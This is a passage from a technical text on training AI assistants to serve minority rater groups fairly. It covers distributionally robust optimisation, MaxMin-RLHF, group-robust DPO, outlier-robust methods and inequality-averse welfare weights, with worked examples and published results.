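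Hashimoto and colleagues use a more cautious relative of CVaR. They consider every way of reweighting the data that stays within a set distance of the original, and minimise the loss under the worst of these. The smaller the groups they want to protect, the larger the distance has to be. In practice, the method chooses a threshold $\eta$ and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\ell-\eta,\,0)^2\big],$$

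where $\ell$ is the loss on one case. Cases with a loss below $\eta$ drop out, and a case twice as far above it counts four times as much.

Their second concern was what happens over time if a developer keeps retraining on feedback from current users. Let $n_k$ be the number of users in group $k$, $R_k$ the group's average loss, $\nu(R_k)$ the share who stay, and $b_k$ the number who newly arrive. Then in the next round the group has

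$$n_k' = n_k\,\nu(R_k) + b_k$$

members. If 1,000 people join each group per round and the share who leave equals the loss, a group with a loss of 0.2 settles at 5,000 users and one with a loss of 0.4 at 2,500. The next model, trained on the average, now gives twice as much weight to the first group. This can raise the second group's loss, so more of its members leave and it supplies even less data.

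The spiral can start even when both groups are served well. In one simulation, two groups began with equal numbers and similarly high accuracy. Random fluctuations then gave one group a small lead, and after 500 rounds of ordinary training the other supplied almost no data. The robust method kept the worse-served group's accuracy at about 80 percent. An assistant that learns from users' thumbs-up clicks could have the same problem. Developers can keep the proportions of hired raters fixed, but average satisfaction among current users will still rise when dissatisfied users leave.

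The method also helped in a test with people. Hashimoto and colleagues trained autocomplete systems on tweets in African-American English and standard American English, and had 1,000 online workers type tweets with them. In a simulation based on the workers' answers, the robust method raised median satisfaction for the minority dialect from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of its users who would keep using the system from 70 to 85 percent. Results for the majority dialect were only slightly worse. These experiments are modest by today's standards, because the language models were very simple, the workers copied tweets assigned to them, and nobody observed real users leaving.

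The main weakness is that the worst-served cases may be careless raters, or people who coordinate to look like a neglected minority. In DICES, Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of 123 raters, or 15 percent, for unreliable work. Without that filter, a rule that protected the worst-served tenth could have protected only people who clicked at random. However, filtering can also remove sincere dissenters, and the DICES filter excluded 14 of 61 men but only 5 of 62 women. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that telling sincere disagreement from error needs more work.

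Hashimoto and colleagues add that the ceiling can be far above any group's actual loss when a well-served group has a few members with terrible results. Training may then concentrate on those members instead of the group with the worst average. The researchers therefore advise against relying on the method for high-stakes decisions such as loans, where particular groups are known to have faced discrimination.

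### Fair on average or fair every time

A developer also has to decide whether to take the minimum before or after averaging. Suppose an assistant can either alternate between two answers, one giving groups A and B utilities of 10 and 0 and the other giving them 0 and 10, or always give a compromise worth 4 to each group.

| Assistant | Group 1 | Group 2 | Minimum of averages | Average of minimums |
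|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternates | 10, then 0 | 0, then 10 | **5** | 0 |
| Compromises | 4 every time | 4 every time | 4 | **4** |

In symbols, with $u_g(x)$ for the utility of group $g$ in conversation $x$, the two objectives are

$$\min_g \mathbb{E}_x[u_g(x)] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_x\big[\min_g u_g(x)\big].$$

Alternation scores higher on the minimum of averages, which measures ex ante fairness, or what each group can expect before anyone knows which answer it will get. The compromise scores higher on the average of minimums, which measures ex post fairness, or how each conversation turns out.

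The argument for averaging first, that good and bad answers even out over many conversations, is less convincing for occasional users. If the assistant picks between the two answers at random, someone who has only two conversations has a one-in-four chance of getting 0 both times.

The same choice arises when the developer uses CVaR to focus on the worst-served fraction. If the developer applies it to single answers, the alternating assistant scores very badly, since half its answers to each group are worth 0. If the developer first averages over each frequent user's conversations, every such user has about 5. Only averaging first identifies the people whom the assistant repeatedly serves badly, because applying CVaR to single answers mixes together everyone's bad experiences.

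A language model can alternate between answers without a schedule because it usually samples them, which makes its policy a lottery. Whether a deliberate lottery can improve fairness depends on when the minimum across groups is taken. Ex post welfare takes the minimum for each answer and then averages over the lottery. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) proves that a lottery can't help in this case, because an average is never higher than its best component. Ex ante fairness averages each group's scores first and then takes the minimum, so a lottery can help. In the example, an even lottery gives each group an expected score of 5, while the best single answer guarantees only 4.

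### Asking instead of guessing

Both options are poor compared with finding out which answer the user wants. If one question settles it and answering costs the user 1 point, both groups get 9. Park and colleagues study when an assistant should ask. In their model, a user has $n$ yes-or-no preferences about an answer, such as whether an email should be formal or a holiday cheap. Every user belongs to one of two clusters with opposite tastes, and each preference differs from the cluster's usual one with probability $p$. The assistant asks about $k$ preferences and guesses the rest. If it gets $B$ of them wrong, the user's utility is

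$$U = n - k - B.$$

The mean objective often favours not asking. Suppose users have ten preferences with no individual variation ($p=0$), and 5 percent of users are in the minority. An assistant that always guesses the majority's tastes gives the majority 10 and the minority 0, for an average of 9.5. Asking one question would reveal the user's cluster and give everyone 9. This lowers the average because 95 percent of users lose 1 point, which outweighs the 9 points gained by the other 5 percent. Even a mild priority for the worse off reverses the result, since any $\varepsilon$ above about 0.51 favours asking.

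More concern for the worse off doesn't always mean asking more questions. Park and colleagues find that when users vary within clusters, the best number of questions can rise with $\varepsilon$ at first and then fall back to zero. This happens because at very high values of $\varepsilon$, the objective concentrates on the unluckiest possible user, whose tastes are the opposite of every guess, and more questions can't rule that user out.

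This odd result depends on the choice of unit. Suppose the developer compares the average utilities of the two clusters instead of the utilities of every possible person. There are ten preferences, and each differs from the cluster's usual one with probability 0.1. If the assistant asks no questions, the highest average it can give the worse-off cluster is 5, which it reaches by matching half its guesses to each cluster. If it asks one question, it can give both clusters an average of about 7.4.

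Park and colleagues also tested the idea on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, with a penalty of 0.3 points per question. The best number of questions was four under the mean objective, nine with $\varepsilon = 5$ and all ten with $\varepsilon = 10$. Nine or ten questions would be too many for an assistant to ask about a meal, but the experiment shows that the right number depends partly on a value judgement.

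In the model, every user finds questions equally burdensome and knows the answers. In practice, someone writing in a second language may find them harder, and someone in a crisis may not want them at all. So a developer who adds questions to help a minority should check how burdensome that minority finds them.

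## Training for the worst-served group

To train for the average, a developer adds up everyone's losses and minimizes the total. Training for the worst-served group is harder because once that group's results improve, another group may become the worst served. The standard solution comes from research on image and text classifiers, and researchers later adapted it to preference data.

### Shifting weight between groups

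Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the highest average loss of any group. If $L_g(\theta)$ is the average loss of group $g$ for a model with parameters $\theta$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta) = \min_\theta \max_q \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta),$$

where the weights $q_g$ are non-negative and add up to one. The two sides are equal because a weighted average is highest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss. The right side also suggests how to train. The algorithm keeps a weight for every group and alternates between raising the weights of groups with high losses and improving the model on the weighted loss.

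Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed a stable version of this algorithm. It multiplies each weight by a number that grows with the group's loss, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\tau L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\, e^{\tau L_h}}.$$

The step size $\tau$ sets how fast the weights move. Suppose $\tau = 1$, two groups start with equal weights, and the majority's loss is 0.4 and the minority's 0.9. The majority's weight becomes $0.5 \times e^{0.4} = 0.75$ and the minority's $0.5 \times e^{0.9} = 1.23$, or 0.38 and 0.62 after rescaling. The model then trains with those weights, which lowers the minority's loss and raises the majority's. With invented losses for the next two rounds, the weights develop like this:

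| Round | Majority's loss | Minority's loss | Majority's new weight | Minority's new weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

In the third round the majority has the higher loss, so its weight starts to recover, but only slightly, because the weights reflect all the losses so far. The weights stop changing when the two losses are equal. An earlier algorithm trained only for the group with the highest loss at each step, which here would be the minority for two rounds and then the majority. Sagawa and colleagues found that method unstable in some settings. Their gradual version adds less than 5 percent to the running time of ordinary training.

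### Why large networks need regularisation

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three datasets in which a misleading shortcut works for most examples. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear in front of water, so a model can do well by looking at the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. CelebA contains celebrity photographs in which few of the blond people are men. MultiNLI contains sentence pairs in which words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction.

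With standard settings, group DRO barely helped on two of the three datasets. Large networks can memorise their training data, so ordinary training already got at least 99.9 percent of every group's training examples right. This left almost no loss for reweighting the groups to reduce, yet the models still failed on new examples from the rare groups.

The remedy was strong regularisation, which prevents the model from fitting its training data perfectly, for example by stopping training early. The table shows percentage accuracy on new examples, on average and for the worst group.

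| Dataset | Training length | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Full | 97.3 / 60.0 | 97.4 / 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | Stopped early | 93.8 / 6.7 | 93.2 / 86.0 |
| CelebA | Full | 94.8 / 41.1 | 94.7 / 41.1 |
| CelebA | Stopped early | 94.6 / 25.0 | 91.8 / 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | Full | 82.5 / 65.7 | 82.0 / 66.4 |
| MultiNLI | Stopped early | 82.8 / 66.0 | 81.4 / 77.7 |

Early stopping without group DRO greatly reduced accuracy on the rare groups in the two image datasets. A model that can't fit every example has to get some wrong, and average accuracy falls least if those come from the smallest group. With group DRO, a penalty on large parameters raised the worst group's accuracy to 84.6 percent on Waterbirds and 86.7 percent on CelebA.

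Small groups still had larger gaps between training and test results, so Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of examples from the group and $C$ is a constant the developer tunes. This adds $C/10$ to the loss of a group with 100 examples and $C/100$ to the loss of a group with 10,000. On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6 to 90.5 percent but lowered average accuracy from 96.6 to 93.7 percent.

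A simpler method gives each group a fixed weight in inverse proportion to its size. On MultiNLI, accuracy on the worst group was 64.8 percent with this method, 66.4 percent with ordinary training and 77.7 percent with group DRO. Small groups don't always have the highest losses, and Sagawa and colleagues showed that for neural networks there may be no fixed weights that produce the group DRO solution.

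These results carry over only partly to preference data. A reward model that memorises each rater's choices would have the same problem of vanishing losses. But the groups in these classification datasets don't disagree. A perfect classifier would be right about all of them, which helps explain why group DRO with early stopping lowered average accuracy by less than 3 points. When raters want opposite answers, helping one group can hurt the others much more.

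### What one reward model does to a minority

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applied the worst-group objective to assistants. It begins with a theorem about why a single reward model serves minorities badly. The theorem's main idea can be understood with simple arithmetic.

Suppose 90 percent of majority raters choose a certain answer, but only 10 percent of minority raters do. If a fifth of the raters belong to the minority, the pooled figure is 74 percent, which is 64 points above the minority's own figure. If a tenth do, the pooled figure is 82 percent, which is 72 points above. The error for the minority is the difference between the groups, here 80 points, multiplied by the share of raters outside the minority. A reward model that reproduces the pooled figure must therefore score answers wrongly for the minority.

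The theorem turns this into a lower limit on the alignment gap, which is how much reward a group loses, after the KL penalty, compared with a policy trained for that group alone:

$$\text{gap} \;\geq\; \frac{\lambda}{64\,\beta^2 L\, D^2}\;\delta\,(1-s).$$

Here $s$ is the group's share of the raters and $\delta$ measures how distinctive its choices are. With two groups, $\delta$ is the total variation distance between their choices, which is 0.8 in the example. With more groups, it is how much further this group is from a reference group than any other group is. As before, $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. $\lambda$ and $D$ describe the reward model's features, and $L$ describes the smoothness of the training objective.

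The limit is higher for smaller, more distinctive groups. It also rises when $\beta$ is low, because the policy then moves further towards responses with higher pooled scores. The direction of these effects is more reliable than the exact size the formula gives. In the proof sketch, the gap depends on the square of the reward model's error, and substituting the paper's limit on that error gives $\delta^2(1-s)^2$, which is a weaker bound for small values.

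Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, but it is narrower than the name suggests. If groups want different things, no shared assistant can serve every group as well as an assistant made for that group alone. This is also true of an assistant trained with MaxMin-RLHF. The theorem explains why pooling harms minorities, but it doesn't prove that the worst-group objective is the best response.

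### How MaxMin-RLHF works

The method first sorts raters into clusters with an algorithm called expectation-maximisation. The developer chooses the number of clusters and starts with one reward model for each. The algorithm then repeats two steps:

1. It assigns each rater to the reward model that makes that rater's recorded choices most probable.
2. It retrains each reward model on the choices of the raters assigned to it.

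Suppose a rater has made three comparisons. One model gives the rater's choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, which multiply to 0.34. Another gives the same choices probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.09. The rater joins the first model's cluster. The sorting is finished when no rater changes cluster.

The second stage trains the assistant. At each step the algorithm estimates the average reward that every cluster gets from the current policy and finds the lowest. It then carries out one round of ordinary reinforcement learning with that cluster's reward model and the usual KL penalty. The objective is

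$$\max_\pi \min_g \; \mathbb{E}\big[r_g(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

To find the lowest reward, MaxMin-RLHF has to compare reward levels between clusters, but pairwise comparisons don't determine those levels. It therefore depends on where each reward model's zero point happens to fall, unless the developer uses other evidence to fix the zero points.

### What the experiments found

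Chakraborty and colleagues first tried the method on GPT-2, a small language model, which they trained to write film reviews. In the simulated feedback, an 80 percent majority preferred positive reviews and a 20 percent minority preferred short ones. Training with one reward model produced positive reviews but did not satisfy the preference for short ones, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short.

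The larger test used Tulu2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 simulating the raters. Each of three datasets had two groups of 40 simulated users with different preferences, 30 for training and 10 for testing. The clustering algorithm, set to find two clusters, assigned every user to the correct group after four rounds.

On the first dataset, Chakraborty and colleagues also measured how well a single reward model predicted each group's choices as one group became rarer in the training data:

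| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 |

Most of the loss in accuracy for the minority occurs by the time the majority outnumbers it 2:1 in the training data, when the model already does worse than a coin toss for the minority. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy could easily miss this, because if the test data had the same 10:1 mix as the training data, overall accuracy would be 0.689, slightly higher than the 0.686 for the even split.

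They then trained assistants and had GPT-4 compare their answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts. These are the percentages of comparisons that the trained assistants won, first by the majority's preferences and then by the minority's:

| Training | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |
| One reward model, 1:1 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
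| One reward model, 10:1 | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

MaxMin-RLHF gave the minority the highest win rate on all three datasets without hurting the majority. With 50 prompts, any one win rate could easily be off by 7 points, so the agreement across datasets is better evidence than any single result.

But comparing MaxMin-RLHF with the 10:1 row overstates its benefit. Its reward models appear to come from an even split of users, whereas the single reward model in that row was trained on ten majority users for every minority user. The 1:1 row is a fairer comparison, and against it MaxMin-RLHF improves the minority's result by 8 points on the first dataset, 2 on the second and 3 on the third. Much of the difference between the first and last rows may come from having enough minority data.

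The tests were also easy because an assistant could please both groups at once. A film review can be positive and short, and with Tulu2-7B both groups preferred the new assistant to the original. Neither test shows what happens when each gain for the minority makes the majority worse off, as in the move from assistant B to assistant C.

### When the worst-served group is also rare

MaxMin-RLHF learns each group's reward model from that group's data alone, so a small group gets an inaccurate one. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) measures this effect. In theory, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. If a group supplies 100 of 10,000 comparisons, a reward model trained only on its data can have about ten times the error of one that learns from the whole dataset.

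One remedy is to train part of the reward model on everyone's feedback. A shared layer picks out traits that matter to raters in general, such as correctness, and each group gets a small set of weights for how much it values each trait. This should work well if groups mostly differ in how much they value the same traits.

They compared the two methods on film reviews with GPT-2 and on school mathematics with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. In the mathematics test, the majority mainly wanted brief answers and the minority mainly wanted step-by-step explanations, though both also valued correctness. They again simulated the preferences. The table gives the minority's average score.

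| Minority's share of data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, shared layer | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, shared layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Both methods fell well short of a policy trained with the minority's true preferences, which scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics. The shared layer was clearly better than MaxMin-RLHF for minorities of up to 10 percent. In mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF was better for minorities of 15 percent or more, perhaps because the group then had enough data of its own and the shared layer only pulled the group's scores towards the majority's.

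The worst-group objective is least reliable for the small groups that have the strongest claim to its protection. It can concentrate training on a group, but if the reward model misrepresents what the group wants, the extra training pushes the assistant in the wrong direction. Collecting more comparisons from a rare group may help that group more than changing the objective.

### Doing it without a reward model

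Group Robust Preference Optimization applies group DRO to DPO, which needs no separate reward model. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, define the objective as

$$\min_\pi \max_g \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi;\, \mathcal{D}_g),$$

where $\mathcal{D}_g$ is the set of comparisons from group $g$. If that set has $N_g$ of the $N$ comparisons in total, each training step works like this:

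1. Draw a comparison at random from the whole dataset, note its group $g$ and calculate its loss $\ell$.
2. Multiply the group's weight $q_g$ by $e^{\tau \ell N/N_g}$ and rescale all the weights to add up to one.
3. Take an ordinary DPO step on the comparison, multiplied by $q_g N/N_g$.

The factor $N/N_g$ corrects for group size. A group with a tenth of the data comes up in one step in ten, but each of its comparisons counts ten times as much. Its weight therefore depends on its losses, not on how often it appears.

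Ramesh and colleagues proved that the algorithm approaches the lowest achievable worst-group loss, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps, so halving the error takes four times as many steps. The proof covers cases where the loss is convex, such as training only the last layer of a language model. It applies to the average of the parameters over all steps, but the algorithm as written returns the final parameters.

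Unlike MaxMin-RLHF, the method of Ramesh and colleagues also adds the group's identity to the prompt, so the policy can learn that users in different countries prefer different answers. In principle, this removes the conflict between groups. They prove that with a completely flexible policy, the robust version of the reward objective has the same solution as the ordinary one, because each group gets its own best policy.

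When the assistant knows each user's group, the weights can help only because real models have limited capacity, data and training time. The result is closer to a set of personalised assistants than to one compromise for everyone, and a developer has to know each user's group to use it as intended. If the assistant doesn't know the group, people who type the same prompt get the same distribution of answers, and the conflict between groups returns.

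In simulations with two groups, the method had a lower worst-group loss than both DPO and a version of DPO that corrected only for group size. Its advantage over the size-corrected version was largest when the groups differed in both size and difficulty. Ramesh and colleagues report no significant advantage over ordinary training when groups have similar amounts of data and are equally hard to learn.

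To test with real opinions, they trained Gemma-2B, a small Google model, on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey questions, using answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Each country had between 309 and 712 questions. They replaced the DPO loss with the squared loss of Identity Preference Optimization, a related method that aims for a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected answers instead of an ever larger one.

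Over five runs, the robust version lowered the highest loss of any country, raised the lowest accuracy and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served countries. It did so by shifting weight to two countries whose answers the model predicted poorly before this stage. However, the training data treated each country's most popular option as the preferred answer and another option, chosen at random, as the rejected one. An opinion held by 45 percent of a country's people could therefore count as wrong, so the experiment does not show fairness within countries.

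### Mixing with the average

Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the worst-group objective can be too conservative, and offer a version that mixes it with the average:

$$(1-\chi)\sum_g \mu_g\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi;\mathcal{D}_g) \;+\; \chi \max_g \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi;\mathcal{D}_g).$$

The developer chooses the basic weights $\mu_g$ and the mixing parameter $\chi$, which runs from 0 for the average to 1 for the worst group. Each group's effective weight is $(1-\chi)\mu_g + \chi q_g$. With five groups, equal basic weights and $\chi = 0.5$, no group's weight can fall below 0.1 or rise above 0.6, so every group always has some influence on training.

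Suppose the same mixture is applied to the utilities of assistants A, B and C, with each group's basic weight equal to its share of the raters. A then ranks first when $\chi$ is below 0.17, and C ranks first when it is above 0.74. Between those values, B ranks first, and B seemed the most defensible choice. A developer who wants the protection of the worst-group objective could therefore get most of it from a moderate $\chi$. Ramesh and colleagues leave open how to tune $\chi$, and a value that works for one set of groups may be wrong for another.

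### Training for the wrong people

Both group DRO and Group Robust Preference Optimization equalise losses rather than utilities, and a high loss may only mean that a group's preferences are hard to predict. Take the earlier groups that split 60–40 and 95–5, whose lowest possible losses are 0.67 and 0.20. At these losses, with $\tau = 1$, the ratio of the first group's weight to the second's grows by a factor of 1.6 each round. After ten rounds it is about 115 to 1, although the first group's loss cannot fall any further. Reducing the second group's loss below 0.67 also does not improve the objective, so the trained model may serve people poorly even when their preferences are clear.

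Whether it is a mistake to concentrate on the group with the highest loss depends on the task. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the same objective but groups problems by difficulty. If the aim is to solve hard problems, high loss is a sensible sign that a model needs more training on them. When the groups consist of raters, high loss often just reflects disagreement or carelessness. Measuring each group's regret instead of its loss would remove much of this distortion, but it requires training a separate model for each group.

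Using rewards instead of losses may not solve the problem. Mukherjee and colleagues state a lemma that the group with the lowest reward under max-min training is the one whose ideal policy is most spread out over different answers. This can't hold for arbitrary reward levels, because adding a constant to a group's scores can move it out of last place without changing its ideal policy. But where the lemma does hold, max-min training favours the group with the weakest preferences between answers.

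Single bad labels cause similar trouble for methods that protect the worst-served fraction without group labels, such as CVaR. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) showed this on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether people will reoffend. CVaR training gave lower and less stable accuracy than ordinary training. After the researchers removed the 1,000 hardest of the 5,049 training examples, in five rounds, CVaR worked well. When they flipped a fifth of the remaining labels, its performance dropped sharply, while that of ordinary training barely changed. Raters who deliberately exaggerate their dissatisfaction could attract weight in the same way.

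Their remedy, DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimisation), discards a small share of the highest losses in each batch, then averages the worst of the rest. With a batch of 200 and a discard rate of 1 percent, it drops the two highest losses and might then average the next 20. On CivilComments, a dataset for detecting toxic comments, the worst group's accuracy was 68.0 percent with DORO, 63.9 with CVaR and 64.6 with ordinary training. On CelebA, DORO raised the worst group's accuracy from 66.4 percent with CVaR to 72.2. Accuracy for that group also varied less from one pass through the data to the next than with CVaR, though still much more than in ordinary training.

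DORO can't distinguish mistakes from rare but sincere opinions, since both have high losses. The smallest group in CelebA makes up about 0.8 percent of the data, so a discard rate of 1 percent could in principle remove the whole group. Zhai and colleagues found that a rate of 0.5 percent worked best on CelebA and that higher rates eventually hurt the worst group. They also used group labels to choose among trained models, because none of the label-free methods they tried was satisfactory. A developer without group labels would probably see smaller gains.

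*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) notes that DORO's algorithm is not guaranteed to converge and can fail even to estimate an average from contaminated data. For human feedback, it seems safer to have several people judge the same answers and check whether a rater's unusual choices are consistent than to discard those choices because they are hard to predict.

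### Oscillation and results on newer models

Training only for the group that is currently worst served can also make the assistant alternate between favoring one group and the other. Suppose the majority's utility is 6 and the minority's is 5, and each update adds 2 points for the group it targets and takes 2 from the other. After one update the majority has 4 and the minority has 7, and after the next they are back at 6 and 5. Training never reaches 5.5 for both, and the final assistant depends on when training stops. Taking smaller steps or changing the groups' weights gradually reduces the swings.

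In *APPA*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) compared three ways to combine rewards from different groups: the average, the minimum, and adaptive weights based on each group's past rewards. They trained Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-0.6B to predict how people in different countries or US demographic groups answer survey questions. The reward measured how close each prediction was to a group's answers, as estimated by another model.

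The adaptive method keeps a running average of each group's reward, combining 80 percent of the previous average with 20 percent of the latest round's reward. Groups with lower averages get more weight, but no group's weight drops to zero. If two groups have averages of 0.8 and 0.7, their weights are 27 and 73 percent.

When predicting how people in different countries divided between the answers, all three models had a higher minimum group score and a higher average with the adaptive weights than with training on the minimum. With Gemma-2-2B, the adaptive weights gave an average of 0.861 and a minimum of 0.843. Across the experiments, they improved the worst group's score by up to 28 percent compared with training on the average.

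Srewa and colleagues attribute the minimum's weak results to discarded information, since each update uses only one group's reward. Part of the difference may also arise because the method is trained on one quantity and tested on another. Their formulas combine rewards separately for each question, so the minimum method appears to maximise the lowest group reward on each question, averaged over all questions. The test instead averages each group's rewards over all questions and takes the lowest of those averages.

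The adaptive weights did not always give the best results. When Llama-3.2-3B ranked answers for US groups, training on the minimum gave a slightly higher worst-group score (0.294 against 0.285) but a much lower average (0.434 against 0.499). When Qwen3-0.6B predicted how US groups divided between the answers, training on the minimum gave the higher average (0.823 against 0.780). All these results come from multiple-choice surveys and models of up to three billion parameters, so they are only weak evidence about open-ended conversation with a large assistant.

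Changes in the worst group's score can be misleading. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) examined attempts to raise this score by searching for better prompts, without retraining the model. On CivilComments, the gain was no larger than picking the best of many prompts could produce by chance. On a multilingual toxicity test, the score hid a real improvement for Amharic because another language became the new minimum. For instance, if the lowest group rises from 60 to 70 while another stays at 62, the minimum rises by only 2 points. The paper also tested four gains for particular groups on two other models, and none carried over.

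## Training with extra weight for the badly served

In *APPA*, giving every group some weight often helped the worst-served group more than training on that group alone. The researchers designed their weights for this purpose. A developer who has chosen an $\varepsilon$ between the extremes doesn't need to design weights, because they follow from the Atkinson formula.

### How ε becomes a set of weights

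Let $s_g$ be group $g$'s share of the raters and $u_g$ the average utility its members get from the current policy. Applied to groups, the formula is

$$W_\varepsilon = \sum_g s_g\,\frac{u_g^{1-\varepsilon}}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

Training needs the gradient, which is the direction in which to change the model's parameters. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla W_\varepsilon = \sum_g s_g\, u_g^{-\varepsilon}\, \nabla u_g.$$

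Ordinary reinforcement learning can already estimate $\nabla u_g$ from a group's reward model. Only the weights are new, so the training loop hardly changes:

1. Generate answers, score them with every group's reward model, and update a running average of each group's utility.
2. Give each group the weight $s_g u_g^{-\varepsilon}$.
3. Add up the groups' scores for each answer with those weights, and use the total as the reward for one round of ordinary training.

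For assistant A, where the majority has 9 and the minority has 2, each minority rater counts $9/2 = 4.5$ times as much as a majority rater at $\varepsilon = 1$ and about 20 times as much at $\varepsilon = 2$. The table also shows the minority's share of the total weight, which would be 20 percent if the mean were used.

| Current assistant | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (9 / 2) | 4.5 times, 53% | 20 times, 84% | 1,845 times, 99.8% |
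| B (7.5 / 5) | 1.5 times, 27% | 2.3 times, 36% | 7.6 times, 65% |
| C (5.6 / 5.5) | 1.02 times, 20% | 1.04 times, 21% | 1.09 times, 21% |

The minority's priority shrinks as the gap closes. At $\varepsilon = 1$, a small change to A that helps the minority is worthwhile as long as each majority rater loses less than 1.125 times what each minority rater gains. At B, the limit is 0.375. These weights depend only on how well the assistant serves each group now, whereas Group DRO's weights depend on all past losses.

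At $\varepsilon = 2$, the two groups' weights for assistant A add up to only 0.06, compared with 1 under the mean. If the developer leaves $\beta$ unchanged, the KL penalty therefore becomes about 17 times as strong relative to the reward, and training may barely change the model. Maximising the equally distributed equivalent $\xi_\varepsilon$ avoids this, because $\xi_\varepsilon$ has the same units as utility. Its weights are $s_g(\xi_\varepsilon/u_g)^\varepsilon$, here 0.28 for the majority and 1.40 for the minority.

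The weights should also come from averages over many conversations, not from the model's latest answer. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that training can guarantee fairness only if it averages returns before applying the welfare function. Small samples cause a related error. If a group's true utility is 2 but noisy batches give estimates of 1 and 3 equally often, its average weight is 0.67 instead of 0.5 at $\varepsilon = 1$, and 0.56 instead of 0.25 at $\varepsilon = 2$. Groups with noisier estimates would therefore get extra weight by accident, which is a good reason to use a running average.

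### Utilities near zero or below

When $\varepsilon = 2$, a group with a utility of 0.1 gets 8,100 times as much weight per person as a group with a utility of 9. If the first group's utility is estimated at 0.05 instead, its weight quadruples. One person with zero utility brings the geometric mean and the minimum to zero. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) describes how this makes it hard to offer differential privacy, a guarantee that no individual's data can noticeably change the result.

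Negative utilities, which reward models often produce, cause worse problems. At $\varepsilon = 1$, a group with a utility of −1 has a weight of −1, so training would push that group's utility down further. At $\varepsilon = 2$ the weight is positive again, but a group at −4 gets a sixteenth of the weight of a group at −1, so the formula favours the better-off group.

The usual repair is to add an offset $\nu$, which makes the weight $(\nu + u_g)^{-\varepsilon}$. In *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026), which trains several agents at once, the error bound depends on how sharply this weight can change. For utilities of zero or more, its steepest slope is

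$$\varepsilon\,\nu^{-(1+\varepsilon)}.$$

At $\varepsilon = 2$, this is 2 with an offset of 1 but 2,000 with an offset of 0.1. A larger offset makes training steadier but weakens the priority for the worse off. Adding 1 to both groups' utilities in assistant A reduces the minority's extra weight at $\varepsilon = 1$ from 4.5 times to 3.3, and adding 10 reduces it to 1.6.

A Kolm-Pollak rule avoids the problem because its weights, $s_g e^{-\gamma u_g}$, are positive for any utility. With $\gamma = 0.2$, each minority rater under assistant A counts about four times as much as a majority rater. If a developer's utility scale has no meaningful zero point, this rule seems better than an Atkinson rule with an arbitrary offset.

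### Learning each group's preferences from limited data

The training loop assumes that the reward models are accurate. Zhong and colleagues study what happens when they come from a limited set of comparisons labelled by group. Their method has three steps:

1. Fit a separate reward for each group. All groups share a small set of learned traits, and each group has its own weights for them.
2. Work out a confidence set for each group, meaning the range of rewards that fit its comparisons reasonably well.
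3. Score each candidate policy by its welfare under the least favourable rewards in those sets, and choose the policy with the highest score.

The third step, called pessimism, judges each policy by the low end of its estimated utilities. Suppose policy P gives two groups estimated utilities of 6 and 6, each accurate to within 0.5, while policy Q gives them 8 and 6. The 8 is also accurate to within 0.5, but the comparisons provide little evidence about how much the second group would like Q's answers, so its 6 could be as low as 3. Q has the higher geometric mean on the original estimates, 6.9 against 6, but P has the higher one on the low-end values, 5.5 against 4.7.

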